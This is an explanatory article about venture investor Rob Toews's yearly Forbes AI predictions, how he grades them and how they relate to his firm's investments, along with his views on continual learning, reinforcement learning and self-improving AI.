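# Rob Toews's Forbes columns and annual predictions on AI progress and policy

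## Who Rob Toews is and how his predictions are made and graded

Rob Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and has written a regular column on AI for *Forbes* since about 2019. Every December he publishes ten predictions about AI for the coming year, and the following December he marks each one right or wrong. During the rest of the year he writes longer pieces about where the technology is heading and what governments should do about it.

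### Career and firm

Toews came to AI by way of self-driving cars. He has an undergraduate degree from Stanford and degrees in law and business from Harvard, and he started out as a management consultant at Bain & Company. According to the firm's own biography of him, Radical Ventures' *Rob Toews*, he worked on autonomous-vehicle policy as a staffer in the Obama White House and then helped lead the strategy team at Zoox, a self-driving start-up that Amazon bought for $1.3 billion. (In a speaker biography, SALT's *Rob Toews*, he led that team outright.)

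After Zoox, he ran AI investments at Highland Capital Partners, another venture firm, where he backed companies such as Domino Data Lab and StackRox, which Red Hat later bought. Radical hired him in September 2021 as its first partner in the San Francisco Bay Area. Balakrishnan reported in *Radical Ventures expands to San Francisco with new partner* (2021) that Jordan Jacobs, Radical's co-founder, wanted people in Silicon Valley. Jacobs singled out Toews's understanding of the overlap between climate science and AI, an area he expected to be a big part of the firm's investing.

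Toews now leads Radical Ventures' Bay Area office. The companies in which he has led Radical's investments include Hebbia, which sells AI agents that search legal and financial documents, and Reka, which builds large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots). He also led its investments in Twelve Labs, Datology, Muon Space, Unlearn and others that Radical describes as still in stealth, meaning not yet publicly announced.

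A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, banks and wealthy individuals, buys stakes in young private companies, and hopes that a few will grow enough to cover the losses on those that fail. Radical does this almost entirely in AI. BetaKit's *Radical Ventures holds $650-million USD final close for new early-stage AI fund* (2025) gives 2017 as its founding year. *Seeding the Future*, a profile by CPP Investments, the Canadian pension manager that anchored Radical's first institutional fund, describes the firm in 2019 as little more than an idea and a business plan. That fund totaled US$325 million. By 2025 Radical had offices in Toronto, San Francisco and London and managed over US$2.5 billion. Its holdings included Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, and World Labs, which works on models of three-dimensional space.

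The firm began with early-stage companies and has since moved to much larger deals. In August 2024 it launched an $800 million fund for companies already growing fast. BetaKit named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li among the firm's backers. On September 15, 2026, Radical Ventures (2026) announced the Radical Breakouts Fund, which it called the largest venture capital fund in Canadian history. The fund had secured a little over US$1 billion at its first close, when a fund can start investing while still raising money. Jacobs said in BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026) that he expected it to reach several billion. The firm plans to invest large sums in about a dozen companies that might one day be worth a trillion dollars each.

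Two deals from the same year show the range of Radical's investments. In July, Radical led a $130 million round in Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company with a platform for building AI agents, at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026). In December, Radical and Khosla Ventures led a $1.2 billion seed round, normally a start-up's first and smallest, for Discovery Loop, a research company that former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean had founded in August. Dean said the company had already run more than 5,000 automated loops in which agents work on improving its own models and systems, the trade site HedgeCo reported in *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

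### The column

The *Forbes* column contains several kinds of writing. Some essays explain a research problem, such as how a model might keep learning after training, and describe who is working on it and why it matters. Others argue a position on policy, for instance on regulation or the sale of advanced chips to China. The column also includes the annual predictions and the retrospectives that grade them. Radical reprints much of this on its blog, in full or as excerpts, in a newsletter that one of its analysts edits.

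Toews has also published two sets of five predictions for 2030, which are not yet due to be graded. In *5 AI Predictions For The Year 2030*, published in March 2024, he predicted that Nvidia's market value would be meaningfully lower than it was then and Intel's meaningfully higher, that people would interact with AIs as naturally as with one another, and that more than 100,000 humanoid robots would be at work in the real world. He also predicted that the terms "agent" and "AGI" would have fallen out of use and that job losses from AI would be among the most widely discussed political issues. *5 More AI Predictions For The Year 2030* followed in mid-2026. In it, he expects Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to be one of the world's largest life sciences companies and rivals to break the dominance of TSMC and ASML in chip manufacturing. He also expects brain implants to make telepathy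 an established way to communicate, AI to need far less energy, and legal rights for AIs to be a mainstream political question.

The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence recur across all the formats. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Toews's 2024 wording was stricter (human level or better "on every dimension"), and he doubted that the idea was coherent. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers set a higher bar, requiring the system to outperform large groups of human experts. The newsletter that carried the second 2030 list also summarized a paper from DeepMind and three universities that uses this stricter definition.

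Toews uses "AI safety" to mean little besides the danger of misalignment, which is when an AI system acts on aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. He considers surveillance and biased algorithms real problems, but he doesn't count them as AI safety, nor does he count a person using an obedient AI to do harm. One of his predictions depends on this narrow definition.

### From prediction to grade

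The yearly cycle starts in December, when Toews publishes ten numbered predictions, each a sentence or two long, followed by several paragraphs on why he expects it. He states that each will happen, without giving a probability. He doesn't name a source for checking whether a prediction came true, and he usually sets no numerical threshold. Only one of the ten predictions for 2025 had one. None in *10 AI Predictions For 2026* did, though three depended on a definite corporate event: Anthropic going public while OpenAI stays private, Sam Altman stepping aside as OpenAI's chief executive, and a large drug company buying a leading protein-design start-up. Most of the rest are about matters of degree, such as whether something will make "significant strides", become less fashionable, or go mainstream.

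The explanatory paragraphs sometimes change what a headline means. In the second 2030 list, one heading reads "AI will consume much less energy than it does today". Toews later explains that he means the energy AI needs for any given task, and that he is not predicting a fall in the total. Someone who read only the headline would check the wrong quantity. The paragraphs can also clarify a vague headline. For 2025, Toews predicted the first "real AI safety incident" and explained underneath what kind of event he had in mind. A year later, he quoted that explanation and graded himself against it.

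Toews grades his predictions the following December, usually a few weeks before the year ends. He goes through them in order, marks each one "Right" or "Wrong" with no partial credit, and explains the verdict in anywhere from a paragraph to a page. He reports the number he got right in the introduction to his next list (six out of ten for 2024, five for 2025). Tunguz, another venture investor who grades his own predictions, gave himself 7.85 out of 10 for the previous year in *2026 predictions*, a score that requires partial credit.

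A prediction that combines two claims still gets a single grade. For 2025, Toews predicted that Donald Trump and Elon Musk would have a messy falling-out and that this would have meaningful consequences for AI. The falling-out was easy to verify. Toews conceded in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025) that judging its consequences took some speculation, since nobody knows what would have happened had the two men stayed friends. He graded the whole prediction as right.

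How much room the method leaves is easiest to see by putting two predictions from the 2025 list next to each other.

Toews's numerical prediction was that robotaxis would win a double-digit share of the ride-hailing market in at least five major US cities. A year later, he checked it against October figures from YipitData, a market data company, for the five cities where anyone could hail a car from Waymo, Google's sister company.

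| City | Waymo's share of ride-hailing, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 24% |
| Phoenix | 16% |
| Los Angeles | 13% |
| Austin | 8% |
| Atlanta | 6% |

Three cities passed 10 percent and two did not, so the prediction was wrong, and Toews graded it that way, writing "Close, but not quite!" Grading it still required choosing a data vendor and a month and deciding what counts as a major city, but anyone who disagreed with him could have looked up the numbers and argued from them.

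His other prediction was "major progress" on AI systems that can build better AI systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, since each improved system would build the next. Toews marked the prediction right, citing three kinds of evidence. Start-ups had built systems that wrote research papers on their own, and reviewers who did not know an AI had done the work accepted three of the papers, two at workshops of a leading machine-learning conference and one in the main proceedings of a conference on language. OpenAI had said that it was building an automated AI researcher, with a first version due in 2026 and a full one by 2028. Investors had funded a group of new companies with the same aim, most of them still in stealth. In the same entry, Toews wrote that nobody had yet got recursive self-improvement to work.

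That verdict is defensible, but a stricter grader could have reached the opposite one from the same facts. An accepted workshop paper is evidence that AI can do research, but not that it can build a better AI. The announcement and the new companies are evidence of effort. Whether this adds up to "major" progress depends on what one meant by the word in December 2024, and Toews had not said what would fall short.

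Toews does not always resolve vague wording in his own favor, though. He had also predicted that web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in a browser, would "go mainstream". Several large companies launched such products in 2025, and a generous grader could have counted that in his favor. Toews asked his readers how many people they knew who used one regularly, and marked himself wrong. He also marked himself wrong on a prediction that AI speech would become indistinguishable from a human's, again without a formal test, citing what anyone notices after talking to ChatGPT for a while. Both verdicts seem fair, but they rest on the forecaster's own impressions.

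The missing probabilities are a separate problem that strict grading would not fix. Forecasters who state probabilities often measure themselves with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people make the same ten predictions and five come true. If one gave every prediction a 90 percent chance, that person scores (5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.41. If the other gave each a 50 percent chance, that person scores 0.25. The second person judged the uncertainty better, but on a right-or-wrong tally both got five out of ten. Readers can't tell from Toews's lists which of the two he resembles. The tally also gives him no extra credit for long shots. His prediction that serious efforts to put data centers in space would take shape in 2025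 drew more derision from readers than anything else on the list, but when he graded it right, it counted the same as the safest guess.

Radical itself has backed a stricter standard for forecasting. When it led a $25 million seed round in Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, Radical Ventures complained that organizations rely on experts who forecast in words like "likely" or "possible", and that such judgments are "difficult to price and rarely scored against reality". Toews publicly scores his predictions every year, which is more than most columnists do, but his predictions would be just as hard to price.

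### An investor's forecasts

Toews's job gives him information that most commentators lack. Founders tell investors their plans long before they tell the press, so a partner who hears many pitches can see where researchers and money are moving while the companies are still in stealth. In December 2025, he wrote that several well-funded start-ups were working on recursive self-improvement and would disclose the work in 2026. An outsider could hardly have known how many there were. On self-driving cars, he can also draw on his years at Zoox and in government.

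The same job gives him a financial stake in the subjects he makes predictions about. Radical makes money if the AI companies it has invested in become more valuable, and it has to persuade pension funds and banks to put billions of dollars into AI. A column in a widely read business magazine can help with both, and can attract founders looking for an investor. An investor tends to back what he already believes in, so his forecasts and his holdings will often agree even if he never thinks about the holdings when he writes. Toews chooses the ten subjects, words the predictions and grades them a year later, and his stake can affect each of these decisions.

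Investing also gives Toews a reason to be accurate, since an investor who believes his own hype loses money, a risk that pundits don't face. But this incentive is weaker in venture capital than it sounds, because one enormous success can pay for many failures, and missing it costs more than backing several failed companies. A venture capitalist therefore has good reason to take bold possibilities seriously. A list of flat "will happen" statements can't show which predictions he considers long shots worth betting on.

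Readers can correct for some of this if they know what he owns. The March 2024 list came with a note that the views were Toews's own, and the news items that follow his columns in Radical's newsletter label the firm's portfolio companies. But his biography mentions investments he has led in stealth companies without naming the companies, so nobody outside the firm can check a prediction against all of his financial interests.

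## How the yearly predictions fared

By his own count, Toews got eight of his ten predictions right for 2023, six for 2024 and five for 2025.

| Year | Score | One of the hits | One of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 of 10 | OpenAI released GPT-4 early in the year | Midjourney took no venture capital |
| 2024 | 6 of 10 | The best closed models stayed ahead of open ones | Stability AI did not shut down |
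| 2025 | 5 of 10 | Several companies began serious work on data centers in space | Web agents did not go mainstream |

Toews also graded his lists for 2021 and 2022, but Radical Ventures summarized the results without counting the correct predictions. For 2021, it admitted to some misses and highlighted two correct predictions, that AI would move to the front of Washington's policy agenda and that researchers would build a language model with more than a trillion parameters. Radical's *10 AI predictions for 2023* (2022) described the 2022 results in much the same way. At least one prediction for 2022 failed. Toews had expected the data and AI companies Databricks, DataRobot and Scale AI all to go public that year, but Databricks was still private at the end of 2025, when Tunguz predicted that it would list in 2026.

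### Hits and misses

Toews's clearest success was his prediction about GPT-4. In December 2022 he wrote that OpenAI would release the model within a couple of months and that it would be a big deal. OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023, and it was a big deal. Toews also predicted a surge in research building on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system. As evidence that it had happened, Toews (2023) reported in *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?* that researchers cited the original AlphaFold paper about 12,800 times in 2023, up from about 6,850 the year before.

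Some of that year's other successful predictions were very easy to fulfill. Toews had predicted that the world would "start running out" of text for training language models, and he marked this correct because a year later it was much closer to running out. That would be true of any year in which developers trained on more text. He had also predicted that some members of the public would begin using driverless cars as their everyday transport. Below that headline, he added that services would open to the public in at least two more US cities besides San Francisco. In grading the prediction, he cited "many dozens" of regular riders in San Francisco and Phoenix, which supports the headline but doesn't show whether services opened in two more cities.

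Both of the 2023 misses were definite claims about money. Toews predicted that David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, would accept outside investment after turning investors down. Holz kept refusing, and the company was reportedly on track for $200 million in revenue. Toews also expected many billions of dollars in new commitments to build chip plants in the United States. Chipmakers had made large pledges in 2022, including $40 billion from TSMC and up to $100 billion from Micron, but they added few in 2023.

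Toews's boldest prediction for 2024 was that Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, would shut down. According to the excerpts in Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2024*, the company was reportedly looking for a buyer and had found little interest, but it survived the year. He also predicted that a US court would rule that training generative AI on internet data violates copyright. A year later, nearly three dozen such lawsuits were under way, and none had produced a meaningful ruling. In *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?*, Toews (2024) conceded that he had been too optimistic about how fast courts move.

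One of the 2024 hits depends heavily on the word "meaningful". Toews had predicted "meaningful" adoption of an alternative to the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. His evidence was state space models, a family of designs. Users had downloaded the best-known one, Mamba, hundreds of thousands of times, and two start-ups, AI21 Labs and Cartesia, had built products on the approach. But he also wrote that the transformer was still dominant "by far".

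Toews's most original prediction for 2025 was that serious efforts to put data centers in space would take shape, and it came true within months. Google announced a project to put its AI chips in orbit, with the first launch as early as 2027, and Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk both took up the idea. The computing is mostly still on the ground, but Toews had predicted only serious efforts. As of June 2026, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), SpaceX had applied to launch a million satellites and planned a first test of its orbital data centers by 2028.

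Toews gave two reasons for the prediction. The first was that solar panels in orbit get almost constant sunlight, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) also treats cheap energy as the main argument for orbital data centers. The second was that space is so cold that the heat from the chips would "immediately and harmlessly dissipate", which is wrong. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels, and cooling is one of the harder engineering problems.

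Toews was too early on web agents. In December 2024 he wrote that Adept, a start-up that had tried to build them, had the right idea at the wrong time, and that better reasoning models now made the technology ready. A year later he explained that the products looked good in demonstrations but did not work reliably enough for everyday use.

The other misses for 2025 look similar. When Toews graded the list, he still expected Meta to charge for its best models, robotaxis to keep gaining riders and a real AI safety incident to happen "eventually". He may be right about all of these, but his predictions were for 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* (2025), part of a yearly review of AI forecasts, found that other people's predictions about 2025 had also mostly overestimated how far AI would advance. It adds the caveat, which applies to Toews too, that people who expect impressive things soon are more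 likely to publish predictions about the near future.

### How good is 19 out of 30?

Over the three years, Toews got 19 of 30 predictions right, or 63 percent. The drop from eight to five probably means little. A forecaster with a 63 percent chance of being right on each prediction would average 6.3 out of 10, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so eight and five would both be ordinary scores. Other investors who grade themselves report somewhat better results for 2025. Tunguz gave himself 7.85 out of 10, and Madrona's *2026* (2025) reports a score of 3.5 out of 5 for the venture firm's own predictions. But each forecaster made different predictions and graded them by different rules, so the scores don't show who forecasts better.

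Toews does much worse if his "will" means a probability of 100 percent. His Brier score is then 0 for every hit and 1 for every miss, which averages to 11/30, or 0.37. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have gotten a better score, 0.25, by answering "50 percent" all thirty times.

He may have been less sure than he sounded. Suppose he privately gave every prediction the same probability, *p*. His score would then be

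0.633 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.367 × *p*²

The Brier score is lowest, at 0.23, when *p*, the probability assigned to every prediction, is 63 percent. It is better than the 0.25 from assigning 50 percent to everything as long as *p* is between 50 and about 77 percent. At 90 percent it is 0.30. So the record is consistent with decent judgment if "will" meant something like "more likely than not", and with overconfidence if it meant "almost certainly".

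Toews has a good defense. He doesn't claim certainty, and columnists write "will" because few readers want ten headlines with percentages in them. The 50 percent yardstick also doesn't suit his subjects, because most companies don't shut down in any given year and most chief executives don't leave. Someone who picked only events with a 20 percent chance and got 40 percent of them right would be an excellent forecaster, even though most of the predictions would be wrong. Judging a bold prediction therefore requires knowing how unlikely it looked at the time.

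A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market site, opened markets on some of Toews's predictions. Each market pays out according to Toews's own verdict, even if everyone else disagrees with it, so the price is the traders' estimate of the chance that he will mark the prediction right. In January 2025, traders gave a falling-out between Trump and Musk a 41 percent chance and major progress on AI that builds AI a 50 percent chance. Toews later marked both right. Manifold's *9. Robotaxi services will win double-digit market share in ride-hailing* stood at 31 percent in February and 17 percent in September. One trader had noticed that Waymo would need to pass 10 percent in all five of its cities and called that a stretch; Waymo did so in three.

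Someone who had bet 100 units of play money on each of the three predictions at the early prices would have got back about 244 for the falling-out, 200 for AI that builds AI and nothing for robotaxis, a total of about 444 on bets of 300. Another 100 on the safety incident, which Manifold traders still had at 40 percent in October 2025, would have been lost, leaving a profit of about 44. This is weak evidence that Toews saw things the traders didn't, because four bets can easily come out ahead by luck and only a few dozen people at most traded in each market.

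The prices also depend on both whether something will happen and how generously Toews will grade it. The traders knew this: when one asked on Manifold's *4. Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable* for the criteria behind his 2026 prediction that talk of AGI would become less common, another replied, "his personal judgment."

### The Klarna prediction

The ninth prediction for 2025 differs between versions of the list. In the excerpts that Radical Ventures published in December 2024, it was about Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted of replacing large numbers of workers with AI. Toews predicted that Klarna's claims would come under scrutiny as it prepared to go public in 2025 and "prove to be wildly overstated". By February 2025, the ninth prediction in the list on Manifold was about robotaxis, as it was in the list Toews graded that December.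 The other nine predictions match.

Neither Radical's excerpts nor Toews's grades explain the difference. The robotaxi version was in place about ten months before he graded it, when nobody could know how either prediction would turn out. That version also didn't help his score, since he marked it wrong.

The Klarna prediction would have been hard to grade. The company did go public in New York in September 2025. A few months earlier, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had conceded that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far and hurt quality, and Klarna had started hiring people for that work again. This supports much of Toews's skepticism. But Klarna still said its AI assistant did the work of hundreds of agents, and an admission of poor quality doesn't prove that the claim was wildly overstated. Toews would have scored five or six out of ten for the year, depending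 on how strictly this prediction was graded.

### Where the predictions touch Radical's investments

The clearest overlap between Toews's predictions and Radical's interests is in the 2022 list. Toews predicted that Toronto would become the world's most important AI hub outside Silicon Valley and China. Toronto is Radical's home city, and two of the four local start-ups he named as evidence, Cohere and Waabi, are in its portfolio. Radical later listed the prediction among the year's significant hits. It is hard to say what would have counted as a miss, because London, home to DeepMind, also had a serious claim to the title, and the ranking depends on whether one counts researchers, start-ups or money. Toews also predicted that Cohere and at least three start-ups using AI on climate problems would each reach a valuation of $1 billion. Radical added an editor's note to the climate prediction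 saying it had invested in ClimateAi, a company in that field.

Toews also cites Radical Ventures' portfolio companies as evidence when he grades his predictions. He marked his 2023 prediction about internet search correct partly because two companies that help businesses search their own documents had grown fast. He has led an investment for Radical in one of them, Hebbia. For 2025, he predicted that researchers would find scaling laws, or regular improvements in performance as developers add data and computing power, in fields other than language. As evidence from biology, he cited two start-ups, Profluent and Nabla Bio. Radical had led Nabla's first large funding round in 2024.

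In both cases the verdict would hold without the portfolio company. ChatGPT changed how people search far more than Hebbia did, and for scaling laws Toews also had Profluent's results, a robotics company's published curves and research from Waymo. But each mention presents a company Radical partly owns to the column's readers as an example of success.

His prediction for 2026 that a large drug company would buy a leading protein-design start-up matters more to Radical's finances. He argued that only a handful of people can build AI that designs new antibodies from scratch, and that drug companies would have to buy the start-ups that employ them. Nabla designs antibodies this way, and a purchase of any company in this small group would probably raise the value of the rest.

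In December 2025, Toews predicted that many more AI companies would begin building custom chips, partly because AI would make chips much faster to design. He mentioned Ricursive Intelligence as a "buzzy new startup" working on using AI to speed up chip design. Weeks later, in *The Race for Self-Improving AI*, Toews (2026) announced that his firm, Radical, had invested in Ricursive's $300 million funding round, and he called the company's founders "literally the best people on planet Earth" for the job. It isn't odd for an investor to back a company he has publicly admired, but when Toews grades the custom-chip prediction, he will be judging a trend that his firm has since put money into.

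### The 2026 predictions so far

As of early December 2026, Toews had not yet published his grades for the year.

His first prediction, that Anthropic would go public and OpenAI would not, looks right. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, with Nasdaq trading to begin the next day. The offering came to about $81 billion, and Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and has lowered its fundraising target because investors were less interested than it expected.

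Toews's prediction that Anthropic would go public in 2026 and OpenAI would not may be his most impressive hit. Traders on Manifold's *1. Anthropic will go public. OpenAI will not* gave it a 38 percent chance in January and only 17 percent in March. By June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave the Anthropic half a 94 percent chance. Other investors had also expected Anthropic to list. Madrona predicted it would be worth $1 trillion, and Tunguz expected OpenAI to list too. Toews stood out by predicting that OpenAI would stay private, but his main argument didn't really support that. He reasoned that companies burning so much cash have to turn to public markets. That argument applied more strongly to OpenAI, which by its own projections needed about $150 billion before it would generate cash, compared with close to $20 billion for Anthropic.

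The prediction that Sam Altman would step aside as OpenAI's chief executive is likely to fail. Toews imagined a staged handover before the company went public, most likely to Fidji Simo, who had led Instacart through its listing. In September Altman was still in charge and said OpenAI wouldn't rush to list, as Estrada reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). A later listing leaves less reason for a handover this year. In March, traders on Manifold had given the prediction a 13 percent chance.

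Two more predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, and there is no public sign that either has come true. Toews predicted that a protein-design start-up would be bought. He also predicted that research details would leak from Safe Superintelligence, the secretive company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and lead the big labs to change their plans. Even if a leak did happen, outsiders would struggle to show that it had changed those plans, since labs seldom explain why they change direction.

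The prediction about depreciation will be harder to grade. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. A company that buys $10 billion of chips and depreciates them evenly over five years records a cost of $2 billion a year. Over two years, it would record $5 billion a year and report much lower profits. If it uses the five-year schedule and the chips become worthless after two, it has to write off the remaining $6 billion at once. Toews predicted that the choice of depreciation period would become "critically important" in 2026, especially because companies were borrowing so much to build data centers. The reasoning is sound, but investors were already arguing about chip lifetimes in late 2025, and he didn't say what would make the issue critically important rather than just a worry for some investors.

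The custom-chip prediction is also hard to judge. In the headline, Toews predicts that many more companies will begin "building" chips, but in the text below he predicts that they will begin "planning in earnest", which is much easier to satisfy and nearly impossible for an outsider to count. In May, traders on Manifold's *6. Many more AI companies will begin building custom chips* put the probability at 35 percent, and one of them sarcastically called it "another well defined Toews prediction!"

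Toews also predicted that brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it, would become a mainstream technology, and that Elon Musk's Neuralink would look less secure as the leader. He expected a wave of new start-ups, more venture money and real clinical progress, but no approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration yet. Readers can check the approvals and investment totals, but Toews has to judge whether the technology has become mainstream.

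## His views on the path to human-level and self-improving AI

In his longer columns, Toews looks beyond the coming year. Between March 2024 and August 2025, he argued that AI can't reach human level until models can keep learning after training, that reinforcement learning could take them beyond human knowledge, and that AI had begun to help invent better AI. He also argued that AGI is a confused name for the goal.

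### Continual learning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference between the prediction and the real text. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged even if a hundred million people use the model.

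In his March 2025 column *The Gaping Hole In Today's AI Capabilities*, Toews argued that AI models' inability to keep learning after training is a basic defect. People learn as they act. Someone who starts a new job gets better at it for months, while a model with fixed weights is no better on its hundredth day than on its first. To teach a model something new, Toews wrote, developers typically have to retrain it from scratch, which takes months and tens of millions of dollars for the largest models. He concluded that "true human-level AI will remain elusive" until researchers fix this defect. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes a similar view. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected even to the term "continual learning", because to him all learning is continual.

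Toews makes retraining sound harder than it is. Developers can train a finished model a little more on new material, which costs far less than starting over. But the same weights store everything the model knows, so adjusting them to fit the new material can destroy earlier knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects modern language models. Most of Toews's argument still holds because these cheaper updates are risky.

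The best reply to him is that a model may not need to change its weights to benefit from experience. Modern models can take in very long inputs, so a user can give one a company's manuals and a record of earlier mistakes. With memory tools, a model can also write notes and read them weeks later. Developers can train a new version every few months to cover what the model still fails to retain. Google launched four Gemini 4 models within about five weeks in the fall of 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), though models released so close together probably share much of their training.

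These workarounds have limits. Notes preserve facts better than skills, and a new version of a model learns what its developer chose to teach it, which may not include a particular office's habits.

By late 2026 the workarounds had gone further than Toews's column suggested they would. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But researchers had not solved continual learning itself. Columbia Engineering reported on a lecture in March 2026 in which the computer scientist Richard Zemel contrasted people's skill at continuously learning new things with what machines can do. In a follow-up, *The Promise and Perils of Continual Learning*, Welch, one of Toews's partners at Radical, still described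 deployed models as static until the next training run.

Whether Toews is right therefore depends mostly on what "human-level" means. If an AI has to match people at everything, it has to learn on the job as well as they do, and his conclusion follows almost by definition. If it only has to do most of the work people do, good notes and frequent retraining might be enough.

### Reinforcement learning and Move 37

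In August 2025, Toews wrote about how AI might surpass human ability. He argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful outcomes of its own trial and error, isn't limited to existing human knowledge, because the system can discover things that no human ever wrote down. In supervised learning, by contrast, a model studies examples that people have labeled, so it can learn only what the labels contain. In self-supervised learning, the method used in the first stage of training a chatbot, a model learns to predict text from the internet. This gives it a broad grasp of what people already know, but perhaps not the ability to go beyond it.

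His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where strong players almost never would at that stage. Most observers thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals have played differently since.

AlphaGo is only a partial example, since it studied human games before it began playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, supports the argument better because it started with only the rules and learned entirely from self-play. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

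The main objection is that Go is unusually well suited to this method. The rules never change, a computer can easily play millions of games, and the winner is always clear. A system can learn to beat humans only if there is some way to judge which results are better. For a business plan or a novel, the judge is usually a person, or a model trained to imitate people's ratings, so human judgment limits the system again. Language models also begin reinforcement learning with a great deal of human knowledge. The training may mainly make them more reliable at finding answers they could already produce occasionally.

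Toews wrote that generative AI had not yet had a "Move 37 moment", and that one might come within weeks or months, or never.

Within fourteen months, in October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before.

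This meets the most important part of Toews's test, since the models found something that no human knew. But it may be less like Move 37 in its influence, because experts first thought the Go move was wrong and later copied it. A proof could be new and correct without changing how mathematicians think, and it will take them time to find out whether this one does.

The proof also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI uses it to train its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but those models were also trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has better evidence. It found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. But reasoning models also use more computing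 power for each answer, so even this finding doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Mathematics is like Go in the most important way, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. The same is largely true of the other long-standing problems on which OpenAI announced results, in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Toews's case is now strong in fields like these, but it is about as uncertain as when he made it in fields where nobody can score answers automatically.

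### AI that builds AI

The idea of self-improving AI dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and the result an "intelligence explosion".

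In November 2024, Toews traced the idea from Good, through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher then 22, had predicted in his essay "Situational Awareness" that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that AI would consume 20 percent of US electricity by 2029. He forecast runaway progress because he believed AI would soon be able to do AI research. Toews admitted that this still had "a whiff of science fiction", but wrote that researchers had begun making tangible progress toward it.

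The modern version of the argument requires only that a machine do AI research well, while Good's required it to be better than people at everything. AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, and once one system can do it, a company can run thousands of copies.

It doesn't follow that progress will explode. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought, sets out a simple model that economists use. Let *A* be how efficiently AI turns computing power into research. Then *A* grows at the rate

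d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly improvements feed back into further improvement. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than that, and if *r* is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which means that in reality something must interrupt it first.

Two effects that slow progress determine *r*. Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The model represents this duplication with λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β represents how quickly this happens. With a fixed amount of computing power, *r* = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 makes *r* 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential, while a β of 0.8 makes *r* 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Nobody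 knows the true values of λ and β for AI research.

The paper's contribution is to account for how long each cycle of the loop takes. If every new generation of AI takes six months to build, progress can be extremely fast but can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. The cycle time would have to shrink toward zero, and training runs and chip manufacturing take time. Ricursive, the chip-design start-up in Radical's portfolio, wants to cut one part of the cycle from years to weeks.

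Toews predicted that 2025 would bring major progress on AI that builds AI, a much more modest claim than predicting an intelligence explosion. He marked the prediction right on weak evidence, mainly AI-written papers and companies' plans. Far better evidence became available in 2026, when the leading labs and outside evaluators began to measure how much AI was speeding up the labs' own work.

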